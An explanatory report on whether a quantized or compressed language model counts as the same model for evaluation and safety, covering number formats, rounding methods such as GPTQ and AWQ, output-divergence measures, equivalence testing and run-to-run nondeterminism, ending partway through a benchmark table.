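# Whether a quantized or compressed AI model counts as the same model in evaluation and safety

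## What does quantization change in a model?

Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers in a format with fewer bits, which rounds them. A large language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Rose (2026), in *Quantization from the ground up*, gives the example of Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose 80 billion weights take up 159.4 GB, about two bytes each. At half a byte each, they would need roughly 40 GB. Savings of this size explain why quantized copies are so common. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the model that the developer evaluated, often made by a third party with a single command.

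A developer's test results therefore describe one set of weights, while many users run another. Whether the results carry over depends partly on whether the rounding changes the model's behaviour, which is an empirical question, and partly on what people mean by "the same model". A *build* is one specific set of stored weights, made at a given precision by a given method and tool. The *reference build* is the baseline for comparison with a quantized build, and is usually the build that the developer released or evaluated.

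### Weights, activations and the KV cache

A model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer multiplies its weights by numbers from the previous layer, called activations. Activations depend on the user's text, and the computer discards most of them immediately. However, the serving software stores the "key" and "value" vectors that the attention layers compute for each token of the conversation, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. This store is called the KV cache, and it grows with the conversation.

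Engineers can quantize any of these, and use a shorthand to show which. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a widely used quantization method, rounds only the weights, to make the model faster as well as smaller. A graphics processor (GPU) generating text for one user spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. *AWQ* reports that for Llama-2-7B on a consumer card, weight traffic exceeded activation traffic by orders of magnitude. Under W4A16, the software expands the weights back to 16 bits just before each multiplication, so the arithmetic is still 16-bit, but the weights have already lost detail. Under W4A4, the multiplication itself takes 4-bit inputs. *ReQAT* (2026) also describes W4A4KV4, which includes the cache. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer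 DeepSeek, describes a narrower use of 4-bit storage and multiplication, for the query and key activations in the indexer, a component of the attention mechanism.

The weights are rounded once, and anyone who has the file can inspect the result. The server rounds activations and cache again for every request, under settings chosen by whoever runs it. Two companies can therefore load the same build and compute different numbers from it, so this report uses the term *served variant* for the build together with the serving software and settings that answer a user's request.

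### Number formats

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which divide their bits between a sign, an exponent that gives the order of magnitude, and a mantissa (or significand) that gives the digits. Rose gives the split in the 32-bit format FP32 as 1, 8 and 23 bits. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, keeps all 8 exponent bits but only 7 mantissa bits, so it has the same range as FP32 with far fewer digits. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, which gives it a smaller range than BF16 but more digits. FP8 comes in more than one version, and E4M3 is the one with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits.

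Integer formats have no exponent, so their values are evenly spaced. INT8 has 256 values and INT4 has 16, normally the whole numbers from −8 to 7. The 4-bit floating-point element, E2M1, has values that are close together near zero and more widely spaced farther from it. According to NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*, it can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the same values with a minus sign.

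The few values a 4-bit number can take can't cover the range of a whole weight matrix, so every 4-bit format splits the weights into small groups and keeps a scale for each. The software multiplies a group's stored values by its scale to get usable weights back. MXFP4 and NVFP4 specify this arrangement so that hardware can handle it directly. MXFP4 belongs to the Microscaling (MX) standard of the Open Compute Project, an industry body. fprox, in *OCP MX Scaling Formats*, dates version 1.0 to September 2023, and *MXCode* (2026) reports a version 1.1.0 from October 2026. In MXFP4, each block of 32 elements shares one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. *M2XFP* (2026) explains that this reduces quantization to shifting and rounding, whereas older group-wise schemes need a 16-bit scale.

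MXFP4 is limited by its power-of-two scales. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* notes that when the ideal scale lies between two powers of two, the format has to round it, which adds error to elements that have only four bits. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 elements, each with a fractional scale in FP8, and one FP32 scale for the whole tensor (the array of numbers that holds a layer's weights). According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), this keeps the largest value in each block at nearly FP8 precision.

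| Format | What each stored element can be | What the elements share | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | floating point, 8 exponent and 7 significand bits | nothing | 16 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | floating point, 4 exponent and 3 significand bits | a scale per tensor or block | about 8 |
| INT8 | 256 evenly spaced integers | scale and offset per group | 8.5 in groups of 64 |
| INT4 | 16 evenly spaced integers | scale and offset per group | 4.5 in groups of 64 |
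| MXFP4 | 0 to 6 in uneven steps, with sign | power-of-two scale per 32 | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | the same values as MXFP4 | FP8 scale per 16, one FP32 scale per tensor | 4.5 |

The two FP4 formats use the same element, so describing only the element does not fully specify the build. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, criticizes descriptions such as "MXFP4-shaped 4-bit weights" for this reason.

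### A rounding example

Suppose a group of four weights is 0.12, −0.50, 0.33 and 0.07. In symmetric INT4 the largest absolute value, 0.50, maps to 7, so the scale is 0.50/7, or about 0.0714. Dividing each weight by the scale gives 1.68, −7, 4.62 and 0.98, which round to 2, −7, 5 and 1. These integers and the scale replace the original weights in the file. At run time the software multiplies the integers by the scale and gets about 0.143, −0.500, 0.357 and 0.071. Kaya defines the rounding error as the restored weights minus the original ones, which here gives +0.023, 0, +0.027 and +0.001.

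Small conventions already matter at this point. Lin and colleagues divide the largest value by 8 instead of 7 in their definition of 4-bit rounding. MXFP4 would pick a scale of 1/8 for this group and round to its own uneven values. The same four weights then come back as three different sets:

| Original | INT4, scale 0.50/7 | INT4, scale 0.50/8 | MXFP4, scale 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
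| −0.50 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| 0.33 | 0.357 | 0.313 | 0.375 |
| 0.07 | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

The third weight goes up in two of the columns and down in the other. All three are "4-bit".

Many tools use an asymmetric (or affine) version, which stores an offset beside the scale so that the 16 levels run exactly from the smallest weight in the group to the largest. For the example that means 15 steps between −0.50 and 0.33, each about 0.055 wide instead of 0.071. The finer step costs storage. With groups of 64 weights, a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, each weight takes

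$$4 + \frac{16 + 16}{64} = 4.5 \text{ bits.}$$

For formats that store only a scale with each block, *MXCode* gives the average bits per weight as the element bits plus the scale bits divided by the block size. This comes to 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 for MXFP4 and 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 for NVFP4, excluding the one scale per tensor. An affine INT4 build in groups of 64 also uses 4.5 bits per weight, but it holds quite different numbers from an NVFP4 build. Halving the group size to 32 raises the affine figure to 5.0, the value Kaya lists for such builds.

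Average storage also depends on which parts of the model are rounded. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes two public 4-bit builds, one of DeepSeek-V3 and one of Kimi K2. Both models are mixtures of experts, meaning that many of their layers contain a large set of parallel sub-networks, the experts, of which a few run for any given token. Both builds use groups of 128. The DeepSeek-V3 build uses an offset and keeps one attention projection at 16 bits. The Kimi K2 build uses no offset and rounds only the routed experts, leaving the attention layers, shared experts and output layer at 16 bits.

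### How the methods choose a rounding

Round-to-nearest rounds each weight separately, as in the example. It needs no data and takes minutes. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) reported in *GPTQ* that until then only variants of this method had been applied to models with 175 billion weights, and that it worked well at 8 bits but lost accuracy at fewer. Later methods keep the small grid of permitted values but change how each weight is assigned to one.

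GPTQ starts from the observation that nobody cares about the weights as such. What should stay the same is the layer's output. The method runs a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model, records the inputs $X$ of each layer, and looks for rounded weights $\widehat{W}$ that make the squared difference between $WX$ and $\widehat{W}X$ small. It works through the weight matrix column by column. After rounding one column to the nearest grid values, it adjusts all the columns still to come so that they offset the error just made. For a single weight $w_q$ the adjustment to the remaining weights is

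$$\delta = -\frac{w_q - \text{quant}(w_q)}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}} \, (H^{-1})_{:,q}, \qquad H = 2XX^\top.$$

The matrix $H$ records how the layer's inputs vary together, which determines how well one weight can stand in for another.

Suppose the inputs to the first and third weights in the example are almost always equal. Then only the sum of those two weights matters, which is 0.12 + 0.33 = 0.45. Round-to-nearest gives 0.143 + 0.357 = 0.500, which is 0.05 too high. GPTQ rounds 0.12 up to 0.143, then lowers the third weight by the same 0.023, to 0.307. That value rounds to 4 steps instead of 5, or 0.286, so the sum becomes 0.429, which is 0.021 too low. GPTQ moves the third weight further from its original value than round-to-nearest does, but keeps the layer's output closer to the original.

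An earlier method did this one weight at a time, always choosing the weight that would do the least damage next, so each row of the matrix had its own order. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order works nearly as well on large layers. Using the same order for every row lets the rows share matrix computations, which cuts the running time by several orders of magnitude. They quantized models of about 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits per weight in roughly four GPU hours.

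AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) also uses calibration data, but only to find which weights matter most. Lin and colleagues rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B, an older open model, to 3 bits in groups of 128. This raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a reference text, from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of weight channels with the largest activations at 16 bits lowered it to 11.39. Choosing the channels with the largest weights instead lowered it only to 22.37, hardly better than choosing at random.

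Mixed storage is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects the important channels by scaling. It multiplies their weights by a factor $s$ before rounding and divides the matching inputs by $s$ afterwards, which leaves the product unchanged apart from the rounding. As long as the group's largest weight stays the largest, the grid keeps its step size, and dividing by $s$ shrinks the error. If 0.12 were the important weight in the example and $s$ were 2, the method would round 0.24 to 0.214, giving an effective weight of 0.107 and reducing the error from 0.023 to 0.013. Larger factors eventually widen the grid's steps and increase the error in the other weights. In the OPT-6.7B test, a factor of 2 gave a perplexity of 11.92 and a factor of 4 gave 12.36. AWQ therefore searches for a suitable setting for each layer. Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can overfit its calibration text, while their method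 uses only average magnitudes from it.

llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, has formats of its own, which it stores in GGUF files. In its common Q4_K format, as *QATFactory* (2026) describes it, 256 weights form a super-block with eight sub-blocks of 32, and each sub-block has its own scale and offset. llama.cpp rounds these too, to 6 bits each, and keeps two 16-bit numbers per super-block to restore them. The overhead comes to 128 bits for 256 weights, so the total is again 4.5 bits per weight. For each sub-block the converter tries a series of scales and keeps the one with the smallest weighted squared error. Calibration data (an "importance matrix") is optional. The popular recipe Q4_K_M stores some tensors in a larger format, and Kaya gives 5.00 bits per weight for the builds in that study.

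A quantized model's file size doesn't show how quantization changed it, and neither does the name of the method. The software Kaya used saves round-to-nearest, AWQ and GPTQ builds in the same 4-bit format with groups of 64, so all three builds of a model have the same bits per weight. One of the GPTQ builds was still so badly damaged that Kaya excluded it. In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues used two tools to make two different 4-bit GPTQ builds of Llama-3.1-8B. The builds averaged 67.97 and 66.91 on the same six benchmarks, compared with 69.23 for the 16-bit model. The gap between the two builds is small, and some of it may be noise.

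Newer work mostly extends these methods. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) notes that early research focused on integers, and *DuQuant++* (2026) is one of several attempts to adapt techniques from that period to FP4 blocks. It rotates the numbers in small groups before rounding, so that a single extreme value no longer sets the scale for its neighbours. *G²PTQ* (2026) still uses GPTQ as a point of comparison.

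### Rounding during training

All of these methods start from finished weights. In quantization-aware training, the developer simulates the rounding during training so that the model can adapt to it. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the steps for its expert weights. The training software keeps a master copy in FP32. At each step it rounds this copy to MXFP4, converts the result to FP8, and computes the model's output from these rounded numbers. It then works out how the output should change and applies the correction directly to the FP32 master copy, as if no rounding had taken place. This technique, called the straight-through estimator, is necessary because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so a calculation that included the rounding would usually find that the change had no effect. When the model generates sample answers during reinforcement learning, DeepSeek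 runs the real 4-bit weights.

Round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ are designed to keep the quantized model close to an existing one, in its weights or its layer outputs. Quantization-aware training can move the weights anywhere as long as the rounded version performs well, so distance from the earlier weights is a poor measure of quality. Developers now fit this training closely to the eventual format. *QATFactory*, for example, simulates NVFP4, MXFP4 or llama.cpp's Q4_K, and if several weight matrices will have to share a scale in the serving software, it makes them share one during training too.

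In 2023 Lin and colleagues wrote that such training could not easily scale to large language models, and Lee and colleagues still described it as hard to apply. The releases described below have made both remarks outdated.

### Pruning and distillation

NVIDIA lists quantization with two other common ways to compress a model. One is pruning, which removes single weights by setting them to zero, or removes whole units such as attention heads or layers. Pruning is closely related to quantization, since removing a weight amounts to rounding it to zero. The quantization method GPTQ is derived from a pruning method of the early 1990s that deleted weights and adjusted the rest to compensate.

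Distillation trains another model, usually a smaller one, on the first model's outputs. The student may have a different number of layers and weights, so the two models can't be compared weight by weight and there is no rounding error to measure. Companies sometimes sell distilled models under a name close to the teacher's, but the student is connected to the teacher through its training data. Distillation can also be combined with quantization. In quantization-aware distillation, the student is a low-precision copy of its teacher, and training brings its outputs closer to the teacher's.

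### Models released in low precision

Several prominent open models were already quantized when first released, so the original is not a 16-bit model. OpenAI released its open models in August 2025 with most of their weights in MXFP4. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company applied this quantization during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The larger model has 116.8 billion weights, of which 114.7 billion are in the expert layers at 4.25 bits each. If the rest are at 16 bits, the file should take up about 60.7 GiB, close to the 60.8 GiB the card reports. The original release therefore averages nearly 4.5 bits per weight.

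DeepSeek followed the same pattern in 2026. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for DeepSeek-V4-Pro lists the experts in FP4 and the other parameters in FP8. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and released the weights later, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The third-party build *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* reproduces the model's specification table, which lists 2.8 trillion parameters, MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations.

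According to Kimi K3's technical report, Moonshot AI applied quantization-aware training from supervised fine-tuning onward, and only to the expert weights. It kept the attention layers, shared experts and routers at higher precision. A user on the model's Hugging Face page quoted this passage to correct another, who had told someone asking for a BF16 version that none existed because Moonshot had trained the model natively in MXFP4. Moonshot may well have weights from before supervised fine-tuning, but they would be a poor candidate for the "true" Kimi K3 because the model had not yet learned to behave as an assistant. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes using 4-bit arithmetic even earlier, during pretraining, the long first phase of training.

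The meaning of a comparison with the original therefore depends on the original's precision. NVIDIA reports that an NVFP4 build of DeepSeek-R1-0528 loses 1% or less on key language tasks, but the baseline is the model's "original FP8 format", not a 16-bit build. To fit DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash onto a laptop with 24 GB of memory, *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) converts most of the expert weights to 2 or 3 bits. It chooses the width for each layer by comparing the layer's outputs with those of the original FP4 experts, so the high-precision baseline there is only 4-bit.

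In August 2026 NVIDIA (2026) published a 4-bit NVFP4 version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already released in 4-bit MXFP4. In principle, a tool can convert MXFP4 weights to NVFP4 without loss by splitting each block of 32 weights in half and giving both halves the original scale, as long as the scales fit the narrower FP8 range. A tool that computes new scales rounds the weights a second time. Both results would carry the same format label, and users could tell them apart only by comparing the stored numbers with Moonshot's.

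## What could "the same model" mean, and how would one test it?

NVIDIA's build of Kimi K3 has Moonshot's name on it and descends from Moonshot's training, but the file is different and the weights in it may be too. Someone who calls it the same model could be right about the name and the training and wrong about the weights. People use the phrase in at least five senses:

| Sense of "the same model" | How to check it | Does a quantized build meet it? |
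|---|---|---|
| Same name | Compare version identifiers, the names or dated strings by which users request a model | Often, because whoever publishes or serves the build picks the name |
| Same training lineage | Trace the weights back to a training run | Yes, though quantization-aware training adds more training |
| Identical stored weights | Compare the files | No, unless the quantized build is also the reference build, as with OpenAI's MXFP4 release |
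| Same distribution of outputs | Compare the builds' probabilities for the next token on the same text | Hardly ever exactly |
| No relevant difference for a stated purpose | Measure the behaviour that matters against a limit fixed in advance | It depends on the purpose, and needs a test |

Many disagreements about quantization come from mixing these senses. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025) ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the Llama-3.1 models and called FP8 "effectively lossless". They meant that accuracy held up, so there is no relevant difference for anyone who cares about accuracy on such tasks. A critic who replies that an FP8 build answers some prompts differently is talking about the distribution of outputs, and both can be right. Whether a build counts as the same model depends just as much on its purpose. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*,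 found builds that maintained their text quality but refused far fewer harmful requests. Such a build might count as the same model for summarizing documents but not for a public chatbot.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), a paper on what a model's "I" could refer to, distinguishes identity with a particular set of weights from identity with a whole family of checkpoints and fine-tunes. A 4-bit copy has different weights, so it is a different model on the first account, but it belongs to the same family on the second. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) ties identity to purpose instead. Two systems of the same kind are identical if they perform the same function, follow the same specification of how they work, and are equally trustworthy. This suits safety evaluation, but no finite test can show that two systems are exactly equal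 in trustworthiness. In practice, evaluators have to test whether the difference falls within a stated margin, which is a statistical question.

### Comparing output distributions

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the quantized build's probabilities $q$ lie from the reference build's probabilities $p$ at one position in a text:

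$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Analysts usually report the average over many positions.

Both builds have to score the same text, because if each generated its own, they would be continuing different texts after the first differing token. *How Fireworks evaluates quantization precisely and interpretably* (2024), from Fireworks AI, a company that serves open models, describes a common procedure. The 16-bit reference build generates answers to a range of prompts. The quantized build then processes those answers and computes its own probabilities at each position, even where its most likely token differs from the one in the answer.

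The most likely answer can change even when the KL divergence between two builds is small. Suppose the reference build gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 and the wrong one 0.49, and the quantized build swaps these probabilities. The divergence is only 0.0008, but the most likely answer has changed. If the probabilities instead go from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is 0.051, over 60 times as large, and the most likely answer stays the same.

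*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models with the originals and counted the positions where the most likely token changed. For a given model and body of text, the share of changed positions grew roughly with the square root of the average KL divergence, whatever the compression method, so four times the divergence means about twice as many changed tokens. This is because a small disturbance of size $\epsilon$ shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to $\epsilon$, while KL divergence grows with $\epsilon^2$.

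Comparing average KL divergences from different texts can be misleading, because the same average can correspond to different numbers of changed tokens. Suppose one text has a divergence of 0.01 at each of its 100 positions, and another has 0.25 at four of its 100 positions and zero at the rest. Both average 0.01. If the chance of a changed token at each position is proportional to the square root of the divergence there, the first text would have five times as many changed tokens, because $100 \times \sqrt{0.01} = 10$ and $4 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 2$. Felicio found that the factor relating KL to changed tokens varied fourfold across models and texts.

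Total variation, a simpler statistic, mostly avoids this problem. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which gives 0.02 and 0.10 in the two examples above. In Felicio's data, the share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times the total variation, though the ratio was lower on code for two models tested later. Felicio also compared pairs of compressed models, across different original models and texts, whose shares of changed tokens were at least 10% apart. The one with more changes had the lower KL in 11% of these pairs and the lower total variation in 1%. Published reports mostly give KL, and thresholds for it deserve some suspicion. Fireworks AI says that KL values below 0.007 generally result in high-quality deployments, but that is a vendor's rule of thumb and may not carry over to other models or prompts.

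### Counting changed answers

Evaluators mostly care about how answers are judged, such as whether an answer is right or whether the model refused. The *net shift* is the difference between two builds in the rate of some behaviour. The *changed-answer share* is the share of prompts on which the two builds' answers are judged differently. It counts every change, whereas changes in opposite directions cancel out in the net shift.

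Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed how far apart the two can be. The team, from Microsoft Research, took mainly Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion weights and compared the 16-bit versions with builds from six 8-bit and 4-bit quantization schemes on ten tasks. They counted a "flip" whenever an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which is the changed-answer share for correctness. In most cases accuracy stayed within one percentage point. The flips were much more common:

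| Model and task | Quantized build | 16-bit accuracy | Net shift (points) | Changed-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B chat, exam questions (MMLU) | GPTQ, 8-bit weights | 63.17% | −0.01 | 0.26% |
| Llama-2-70B chat, exam questions (MMLU) | AWQ, 4-bit weights | 63.17% | −0.76 | 4.05% |
| Llama-2-7B chat, exam questions (MMLU) | GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 47.21% | −0.58 | 8.26% |
| Llama-2-7B chat, physical common sense (PIQA) | bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 77.20% | 0.00 | 6.09% |
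| Command R+, school mathematics (GSM8K) | bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 69.52% | 0.00 | 12.43% |

The last two builds scored exactly as well as their 16-bit originals. The low figure for GPTQ with 8-bit weights shows that the multiple-choice tests themselves added very little noise. The counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised them by 20–40% on multiple-choice tasks.

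Dutta and colleagues explain why gains and losses balance so well, even though a model that is usually right has more right answers to lose and a wrong answer to a four-option question can change to only one right option. Their explanation is the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best options. Rounding mostly changes answers where this gap is small, and it tends to be small where the model is wrong. For Llama-2-70B chat on MMLU, the average gap was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. With 4-bit bitsandbytes quantization, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed, or about 3.2% and 4.9% of all questions. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, which added 2.4 points and offset most of the 3.2 points lost, so accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a related finding from another study of GPTQ,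 where confidence in 4-bit builds fell most on questions for which the full model's confidence was already low.

It is harder to say whether the flips matter to users. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. The 16-bit Llama-2-70B chat model scored 7.43 out of 10, and its six quantized builds scored between 6.80 and 7.23. But some quantized builds of the 13B model scored higher than the original. The team attributed this to noise in GPT-4's grading, which also affects the 70B scores. They also read the answers themselves and found the quantized ones clearly worse, but acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. They describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, though the change may not be harmful.

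Equal numbers of changes in each direction can be harmless if the prompts are interchangeable, as exam questions more or less are, but not in a safety test that mixes dangerous and innocent requests. A build that newly answers 40 dangerous requests and newly refuses 40 innocent ones has the same refusal rate as before, although it has become worse on both kinds of request. Evaluators should therefore compute the net shift separately for each kind of prompt.

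### Testing for equivalence

Suppose two builds answer the same 1,000 questions. The quantized build loses 40 answers that the reference build got right and gains 40 that it got wrong. The net shift is 0 and the changed-answer share is 8%. Another 1,000 questions would not balance so neatly, so the next step is to estimate the uncertainty. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains among $n$ prompts, the standard error of the net shift is

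$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{80}}{1000} \approx 0.9 \text{ percentage points.}$$

Multiplying by 1.645 gives a 90% confidence interval of about ±1.5 points.

The *equivalence margin*, fixed in advance, is the largest difference that still counts as irrelevant. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks whether the data rule out both a loss and a gain as large as the margin. Running both tests at the 5% level is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. The quantized build passes with a margin of ±2 points but fails with ±1 point. At this share of changed answers, passing with ±1 point would take more than 2,100 questions, even if the net shift were exactly zero.

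The test is much more precise when both builds answer the same questions. If each build had answered a separate set of 1,000 questions and got 70% right, the interval would have been about ±3.4 points, too wide for either margin. When the questions are the same, the precision from a given number of prompts depends largely on the share of answers that changed, so that share is useful even to someone who only cares about the net shift.

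Papers on compression more often report a McNemar test, which also uses only the changed answers. If quantization pushed answers in neither direction, losses and gains would be about equally common. The test computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and reports a significant difference at the 5% level when this exceeds 3.84. For 40 losses and 40 gains it is 0. A low value doesn't show that two builds are equivalent, though, because a test with few prompts rarely finds anything. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that compressed models are "near-lossless", and its authors committed in advance not to read a failure to find a difference as equivalence. Some invented results show how the two tests can disagree:

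| Prompts | Losses | Gains | Net shift (points) | McNemar $\chi^2$ | 90% interval | Within ±2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 to +1.5 | yes |
| 50 | 6 | 2 | −8 | 2 | −17 to +1 | no |
| 20,000 | 900 | 700 | −1 | 25 | −1.3 to −0.7 | yes |

With 50 prompts, McNemar's test finds no significant difference even though the build may have lost 17 points of accuracy. The interval behind that figure is only approximate with so few changes. With 20,000 prompts, the difference is highly significant but too small to matter under the chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, reports real cases of this kind. For four models, McNemar's test found a difference between the languages, but it never exceeded 4.8 points, well inside the margin of ±10.

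The verdict depends heavily on the margin. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of tutoring by language models, applied TOST to 15 pairs of experimental conditions. Three pairs were equivalent at ±5 points and all 15 at ±10. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the data can get almost any verdict. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises setting the margin beforehand and basing it on something concrete, such as a service requirement or known measurement noise. It also uses a stricter 95% interval, which in the example with 1,000 prompts would be about ±1.75 points, still within the ±2 margin. A margin written into a safety certificate would need a similar justification.

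### Failures too rare to observe

Some of the behaviours that matter most for safety happen so rarely that a test may not contain a single case. If a build fails with probability $p$ on each prompt, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$ at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

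A model that fails on none of 1,000 test prompts could still fail on up to 0.3% of similar requests, or 3,000 in a million. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

This makes it easy to miss a large relative change. Suppose the reference build fails once in 100,000 prompts and the quantized build once in 400. The quantized build fails 250 times as often, but it still has an 8% chance of getting through 1,000 prompts without a failure. If neither build fails, the standard error formula above gives zero, which would suggest perfect certainty, so the $3/n$ limit is the right figure to report. The limit also assumes that the test prompts resemble the requests users will send. Attackers look for prompts that cause failures, so the limit offers little reassurance against them.

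### How much do identical weights vary?

Even two runs of the same build can give different answers. This is expected when the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, but it also happens at "temperature 0", where the software always takes the most likely token. Computers round after every floating-point addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 0.1.

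*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about Richard Feynman. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The paper attributes the differences to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The size of the batch changes the order in which numbers are added, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. With software that keeps that order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

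Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that answers at temperature 0 differed across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The probabilities of the leading tokens varied much more in BF16 than in FP16 or FP32. The paper recommends FP32 to researchers who need reproducible results.

Caching can change a model's output even when everything else stays fixed. Servers often keep the KV cache for the beginning of a conversation and reuse it for the next request. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with 80 tasks in which a model calls software tools over several turns, sending one request at a time. Repeated runs without reuse matched in every token. When runs with and without reuse were compared, Qwen2.5-7B's output differed on 37.4% of the tasks at 16 bits and on 82.5%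 with a 4-bit Q4_K_M build. These figures are high partly because a task counts as different if a single token changes anywhere in about ten requests. On school mathematics problems, the changes helped in some cases and hurt in others, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

The jump from 37.4% to 82.5% seems to come mostly from the arithmetic. Expanding the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits and running them through the ordinary 16-bit software reduced the differences to about the level of the original 16-bit build, even though the weights kept their rounded values to within 16-bit precision. The served variant matters here as well as the build, and a noise level measured on the reference build may be too low for the quantized one.

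This variation is small per token compared with the direct effect of quantization. When Fireworks AI compared a 16-bit Llama 3.1 8B with itself, the most likely token differed at 0.015% of positions in the generated text. With quantization, it differed at 1.7% to 2.9% of positions, depending on how much of the model the company quantized. But small rates add up over a long answer. If changes were independent, a rate of 0.015% would give about a 14% chance of at least one changed token in 1,000.

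An evaluator can measure this noise floor by running the reference build twice, under the conditions users will meet, and counting the changed answers. If the two runs differ on 3% of prompts, and the quantized build differs from the reference build on 8%, then not all of that 8% is due to quantization. This is harder to measure for outsiders testing a commercial service, because they can't see the server's load, hardware or cache.

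## Does a quantized model keep the same capabilities?

On most benchmarks, an 8-bit version of a model scores about as well as the original, and a good 4-bit version of a large model comes close. Losses are larger below 4 bits and in small models. They may also be larger when a model reasons at length or works as an agent, using software tools over many steps. Many comparisons are too small to detect a loss of a few points, so a reported result of "no difference" often means only that the comparison found no large loss.

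The best-known early evidence comes from October 2024, when the software company Red Hat reported that 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1, in three sizes, kept over 99% of the original's average score on one set of academic tests and at least 96% on a harder set. The harder set is the fairer check because the team had tuned its quantization settings on the easier one. But Llama 3.1 mostly gave short, direct answers, whereas current open models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning first, which gives a small error more chances to affect the answer.

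### Qwen3.8 27B from 16 bits to 1

Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B, an open reasoning model, on 14 August 2026. Twelve days later, *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026) compared the BF16 original with smaller builds by Unsloth, which publishes quantized versions of popular models, on three benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, IFBench checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks for an agent, each with a three-hour limit in this test. Migdał kept the KV cache at 16 bits throughout, so only the weights differed. On GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench, the BF16 scores matched those published by Alibaba's Qwen team, which suggests that the test was set up correctly.

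| Build | File size | Average bits per weight | GPQA Diamond | IFBench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 55 GB | 16 | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| Q8_0 | 29 GB | 8.4 | little difference | no change | not run |
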